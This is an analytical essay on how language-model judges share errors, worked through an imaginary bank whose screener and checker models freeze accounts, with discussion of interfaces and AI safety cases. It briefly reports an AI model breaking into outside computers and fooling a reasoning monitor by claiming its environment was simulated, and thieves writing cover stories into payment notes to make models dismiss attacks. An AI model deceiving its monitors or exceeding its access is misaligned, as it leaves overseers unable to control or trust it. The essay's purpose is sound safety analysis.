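Asking a second model, preferably from another company, helps only to the extent that the two models' errors are independent. The errors of two Patriot batteries were not independent when both mistook the same jet for a missile. Researchers have measured how much language models' errors overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had been guessing. In a larger collection of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with an expected 13 percent. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, as did more accurate models, even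 when they came from different companies.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that decide which of two answers is better. Other software often uses such verdicts directly, for instance to train another model. The researchers convert the overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

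Suppose two judges are each wrong 8 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.64 percent of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8 percent (0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92). A program that acts only when the two agree would then be wrong about 5 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent if it relied on one judge and less than 1 percent if the two judges' errors were independent.

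Three smaller pieces of evidence agree:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one model knew the answer to 98 percent of the questions, but the vote often buried it.
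- For rough numerical estimates by small models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. At that level, thirty answers are worth fewer than two independent ones.

Any group of judges, human or not, can make the same mistakes when questions are hard or the answer key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by the errors of weaker models, and the correlation among the strong models hardly changed. They could not identify the cause, but it makes little difference when a program counts the votes, because the votes are misleading either way.

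Mixing strong and weak models helps a little. When the researchers added five weaker models to six strong ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90 to 91.5 percent. But the three strong judges from different companies were more accurate on their own, at 93.3 percent, even though they shared many errors.

The models make the errors, but the receiving system is at fault for treating their agreement as proof. The evidence that models' errors overlap is strong, since several groups found this with different models and questions. The effect on working systems is less certain, because nearly all of these measurements come from test questions with known answers.

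Anthropic's incidents give one example, from outside such tests, of how a second model could have passed on the first one's error directly. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the break-ins. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, caught the other incidents it was tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. A record of which outside computers the model had reached would have been better evidence, since it did not depend on what the model wrote.

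## Analysing the interfaces of a language model, with a worked example

In 2022 the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter had flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. On average, customers lost access to all their money at the bank for at least two weeks. The filter had raised only a suspicion, and the bank could have responded in ways that did not harm customers.

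*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a model that a bank uses to talk to customers, sort their cases into fraud, scams and disputes, and pass them on. The imaginary bank below goes further by letting models freeze accounts without any person taking part. One language model, the screener, reads every payment and flags the suspicious ones. Another, the checker, reads each flagged payment and confirms or rejects the flag. When the checker confirms a flag, account software freezes the customer's account.

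### How much the checker adds

Suppose customers make 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. The screener catches 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest payments, so it produces 90 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 8 percent of its flags are right, so the bank wants a checker.

The checker confirms 90 percent of the true flags, or 81 a day. How much its agreement is worth depends on how many of the false flags it repeats:

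| | Checker repeats 1 percent of false flags | Checker repeats 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct freezes a day | 81 | 81 |
| Wrong freezes a day | 10 | 600 |
| Share of freezes that are right | 89 percent | 12 percent |

At 60 percent, the checker is hardly better than no checker, and it lets through nine frauds that the screener had caught. If each freeze lasted two weeks, as at Wells Fargo, about 8,400 innocent customers would be locked out at any time, compared with 140 at 1 percent.

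Both rates are assumptions, but studies of correlated errors make a high rate plausible. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. The screener and the checker also read the same payment record, so an honest customer's unusual purchase may look suspicious to both.

Testing each model alone could easily miss the problem. Suppose testers give the checker 10,000 honest payments picked at random, and it wrongly confirms 1 percent of ordinary ones. The screener would also get only about ten of the 10,000 wrong. If the checker repeats 60 percent of those mistakes, it makes about 106 errors instead of 100, a difference that chance could easily produce. Testers could instead use 100 payments that the screener had wrongly flagged, which the bank accumulates in less than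 three hours. They would then see about 60 errors, rather than the one expected from a 1 percent error rate.

The checker may also confirm fewer than the assumed 90 percent of true flags. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested language models on security alerts in a simulated computer network modelled on Google's. A model removed 90 percent of the false alarms it saw, but it also dismissed 31 to 44 percent of the real attacks. A bank checker that removed 90 percent of false flags and 40 percent of true ones would leave 54 correct freezes and 100 wrong ones. The bank would then miss 46 of the day's 100 frauds, 36 of them because of the checker.

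### The four interfaces

Two interfaces matter besides those on either side of the checker, because the screener depends on what the payment system gives it and a customer may need to object to a freeze. The table lists what each receiver is likely to assume, what may go wrong, and what the bank should do about it.

| | Payment system to screener | Screener to checker | Checker to account software | Account software to customer and staff |
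|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Message** | Amount, time, payee and the payer's note | A flag, a reason and the payment record | A verdict on the flag | A freeze and a notice |
| **Receiver's assumption** | The record is complete and the note is harmless | The screener had good grounds | The checker judged independently | The bank has established fraud |
| **Silence** | Payments go unscreened; apply fixed spending limits | Looks like a quiet hour; send regular test flags | No verdict; hold the one payment and alert staff | The customer cannot object; let the freeze expire |
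| **Delay** | The money may leave first; briefly hold large payments | The flag may concern money already gone; add the time | A person may already have decided; ignore late verdicts | The customer finds out at a shop; send the notice with the freeze |
| **Unknown label** | A new payment type; send it to staff | An unfamiliar reason; return "unknown" | Reject the message and hold the payment | Staff cannot interpret the freeze; show them the evidence |
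| **New model version** | The number of flags may change; replay past payments first | Old error rates no longer apply; retest the pair | "Fraud" may mean something looser; accept only approved versions | Old and new freezes may differ; record the version |
| **Main safeguard** | Fixed rules that the note cannot alter | Tests on the screener's own false flags | No freeze without a valid verdict | A time limit on every freeze |

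*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies Leveson's method to AI systems. For every command, the analyst asks what happens if a controller fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time. With a command to freeze an account, these failures mean that a thief empties the account, an innocent customer can't pay the rent, the money leaves before the freeze, or the freeze outlasts the reason for it. Asking about duration, which a list of messages does not naturally include, suggests a time limit on freezes. If the bank lifted every freeze after a day unless a person renewed it, the number of locked-out customers would fall from 8,400 to about 600, even if the models made just as many mistakes. However, a thief might regain access to an account if staff were too slow to renew a correct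 freeze.

### Design rules and their costs

The checker needs an **explicit "unknown" answer** for cases it cannot judge, and the account software must not treat that answer as a yes or a no. Suppose the checker in the 60 percent case returned "unknown" for 500 of the 600 false flags it would otherwise confirm, and for 20 of the 81 true ones. The share of correct freezes would rise from 12 to 38 percent. But staff would have to review 520 cases a day, which at ten minutes each is a full day's work for about eleven people.

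A confidence threshold is one way to produce an "unknown". Canale let the model close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the alert's separate risk score was below 0.9. This recovered about a third of the attacks that the model had dismissed. A stronger arrangement used a fixed policy to send the riskiest alerts directly to human analysts, bypassing the model. About 80 percent of the detected attacks reached analysts this way. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated networks, but it dismissed four in three new ones. The bank could similarly send every flagged payment above a certain amount straight to staff.

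**An interface should have a safe default for when a system does not answer.** Card networks already need one. When a bank's systems do not answer in time, Visa "stands in" for the bank and approves or declines the payment according to preset rules. The payment company Paymentology offers banks two versions, described in its technical guide *Stand-in Processing*. One declines every payment, and the other approves payments that meet the bank's criteria and declines the rest.

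If the imaginary bank's checker fails for an hour, about 45 flagged payments will be waiting, of which only about four are fraudulent. Freezing all the accounts would lock out about 41 innocent customers. Letting all the payments through would allow about four frauds and give criminals a reason to overload the checker. Holding only the flagged payments until someone can look at them is a better default, but it delays about 41 honest payments, some of which may be urgent.

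**Labels should be no broader than the action needs.** In its summary of the Wells Fargo order, the CFPB objected that the bank froze accounts "when lesser restraints were available". In the imaginary bank, "fraud" might mean that someone has stolen a card number, tricked the customer into making a payment, or taken over the whole account. The bank can block a stolen card, and it can hold a suspicious payment and call the customer. Only a takeover clearly calls for freezing the account, so the checker should have a separate label for it. The drawback is that the checker can now confuse one kind of fraud with another. If it mistook a takeover for a stolen card, the bank would block the card and leave the account open to the thief.

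According to Hunt-Fuhr, Marker and Tran, who write for a financial consultancy, an earlier order in 2022 barred Bank of America from freezing accounts solely because of an automated fraud filter. If the checker repeated most of the screener's mistakes, a bank would have a weak argument that the two were more than a single filter.

The bank should test the whole chain by running past payments with known outcomes through both models and the account software, and counting the accounts the software would have frozen. The payments should include kinds of fraud not used to tune the system. Canale's complete system caught 61 percent of attacks in the first three simulated networks, but only 17 percent of attacks of types held back from tuning.

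A test can also be wrong. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which bank customers merely resembled people on sanctions lists. The models passed one safety test only because of an error in the data, which the researcher discovered after running a simple rule on the same cases. Running such a rule alongside the models takes little effort. Repeating the whole test is a larger burden, because the bank must do so whenever anyone changes a model, a prompt or a label, and this will delay improvements, including ones that would catch more fraud.

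The account software can detect some faults by monitoring the share of flags the checker confirms, without knowing which verdicts are wrong. When the checker wrongly confirms 1 percent of false flags, it confirms about 8 percent of all the flags it receives, or four an hour. When it wrongly confirms 60 percent, it confirms 62 percent of all flags, or 28 an hour. If an update caused such a jump, the software could detect it within an hour, stop freezing accounts and hold payments instead. This would not work if the checker had wrongly confirmed 60 percent of false flags from the first day, because the high rate would look normal. A real wave of fraud could also raise the rate, and the software would then stop freezing accounts when the bank most needed to freeze them.

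Other faults do not appear in the numbers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied hazard analysis to a safety tool built around a language model and found hazards that included unlogged model calls, two documents that came from different model versions without anyone noticing, and a report released with unresolved errors. The bank could reduce these risks by putting a version number on every message and making the account software refuse any message without one. It should also run an outside check, of a kind that never reached the Tornado's crew in 2003, by sending made-up payments through the chain every few minutes. A missing answer would show that a link had failed.

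**Each interface should have an owner.** The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, recommends that banks make particular people responsible for each key activity in a model's life. It also recommends considering the combined risk from models that depend on each other or share data and assumptions, as the screener and checker do. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks of these systems under their general duties, and that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use them.

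The owner of the link between the checker and the account software needs the authority to stop all freezes at night without asking anyone. Otherwise the owner can only report the problem. Ownership is a procedural safeguard, the type that the American military standard MIL-STD-882E ranks lowest, so it should support the other rules, not replace them.

Most of these rules send difficult cases to the same people. If the checker failed for a whole day, staff would have to review all 1,090 flags. At ten minutes per flag, that would take about 23 people a full day. The bank must either pay for staff who usually have less to do or decide in advance which payments to release without a review.

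### What a developer can claim without knowing the receiving systems

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The imaginary bank could write one because it knows what each verdict triggers. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know what the model's outputs will trigger, since one customer may use it to draft letters and another to freeze accounts.

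The developer does not know even what share of freezes will be correct. Suppose another bank has the same number of payments but only ten frauds a day. In the favourable 1 percent case, the same screener and checker would produce about eight correct freezes and ten wrong ones. Only 45 percent of freezes would be correct, compared with 89 percent at the original bank.

In 2025, Google DeepMind tried to assure a model alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because this would take both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its situation, and tests suggested that the model fell short. If such an argument holds everywhere, every customer can rely on it. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found it unclear whether "AI model" included the tools, memory and protective filters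 around the model. The argument also did not describe where in Google people would use the model.

The reviewers also showed that severe harm does not require stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The imaginary bank could fail in the same way if it gave a faulty checker direct control over accounts, even if a developer had proved that the checker could not scheme.

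*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally to declaring a finished model safe because testing found no serious problem. It argues that no other safety-critical industry would accept this without examining the broader system and the decisions made during development.

Several safety engineers instead favour arguing for the safety of each deployment separately. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) calls for a case that covers the whole system and its context, even when the system uses a general-purpose model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, extend this approach to companies that build other developers' closed models into safety-critical systems. The main difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that the development of these models may be too complex for established methods tied to a particular context. The bank would have to make its case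 without being able to inspect the model's training data or inner workings.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want developers to supply part of the safety argument and state the conditions under which it holds. They reached this view after role-playing staff at a fictional robot manufacturer that wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write its software. They tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case but could not, because it covered only use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which customers do not receive with the model. The safety case also addressed only severe harm, which they took to mean losses above $1 billion, while the manufacturer wanted to keep its losses below $10 million.

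Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish their assumptions about use, the known ways a model fails, and test results for one identified configuration. Makers of car and railway components already provide similar information. In the exercise, moving the coding agent from Gemini 2.5 to a later version would have suspended its permission to add code until the company had validated it again. The exercise, which involved a small team over 12 weeks, produced no evidence that the proposed controls work, but it shows why a customer could not simply adopt the developer's argument.

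McDermid and colleagues are more doubtful about assessing components apart from their use, because the possible uses vary so much. In their example, a car manufacturer may fit one electric motor to each wheel, one to an axle, or some combination, and analysing every arrangement is harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. McDermid and colleagues instead propose a modular safety case, in which an argument about the general-purpose model supports an argument about the system that contains it.

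For the imaginary bank, the most convincing solution is for the developer to state conditions for using the checker and for the bank to argue that its own deployment is safe. The developer could report how often one version of the checker wrongly confirmed flags on honest payments in a described test, how often it answered "unknown", and how long that version would remain available. It could also warn customers not to use the checker on another model's flags until they had measured how many errors the checker and that model shared. The bank would then measure the shared errors on its own false flags and argue that its freezes were safe enough, so each side would claim only what it could test. Developers might still write conditions so broad that they mainly shift blame, so a condition should count only if customers can check whether they have met it.

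### Where the comparison with military systems fails

Patriot's software could apply only the criteria its designers had given it, but a language model can use other information. If a customer has told the bank about a trip abroad, the checker can read the message and see why a foreign payment is probably legitimate. It can also explain its doubts or ask the customer a question.

These abilities do not guarantee good judgement. In Canale's basic setup, the model could dismiss an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.7, and it still dismissed between a third and almost half of the attacks. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested models on money-laundering alerts, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of suspicious cases a system catches with the share of its flags that are right. A language model working alone scored 0.41, while two conventional machine-learning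 models scored 0.51 and 0.56. The bank might do better with a conventional screener, which might also make different mistakes from a language model checking its flags.

Language models also have no equivalent of a Mode 4 reply, which depends on a secret code. The checker's "confirmed" is ordinary text that the model could generate with or without a good reason. The bank can add a digital signature to prove which model and version sent the verdict, but the signature does not make the verdict more likely to be true.

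Language models also differ from military systems in how much they change, though only by degree, since the Army repeatedly updated Patriot's software too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification, with AI systems that developers keep retraining, updating and connecting to new tools. A model's behaviour also depends on its prompt and on the documents it retrieves, so the bank can change the checker's behaviour without changing the model. The bank can insist on a fixed version of the model, but it then gives up improvements and must still switch when the developer withdraws that version.

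The most serious difference is that an opponent can write part of what the model reads. A thief chooses the note attached to a payment, and both the screener and the checker may read it. In Canale's tests, attackers who wrote cover stories into the fields they controlled caused the model to dismiss even more attacks. The complete system, in which a fixed policy made many decisions before the model did, missed none of the seven attacks that an adaptive attacker tried to hide. With only seven attacks, this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 35 percent.

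An enemy could also imitate an unencrypted IFF reply, but in the 1994 and 2003 shootdowns nobody was deliberately making a friendly aircraft look hostile. A thief, however, will keep trying different notes until one gets past both models, so error rates measured on accidents and ordinary payments can mislead a bank. The bank should not let the note reduce a payment's risk score, even though this means ignoring some honest explanations.

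The bank's task is easier in some ways. It can store every input and run yesterday's 1,090 flags through a new checker before using it, whereas the investigators of 1994 could not repeat the failed IFF exchange. The bank can also reverse a freeze, and customers whose accounts are wrongly frozen will usually complain quickly. But complaints help only if someone has the time and authority to act on them, and the Wells Fargo freezes lasted at least two weeks on average.
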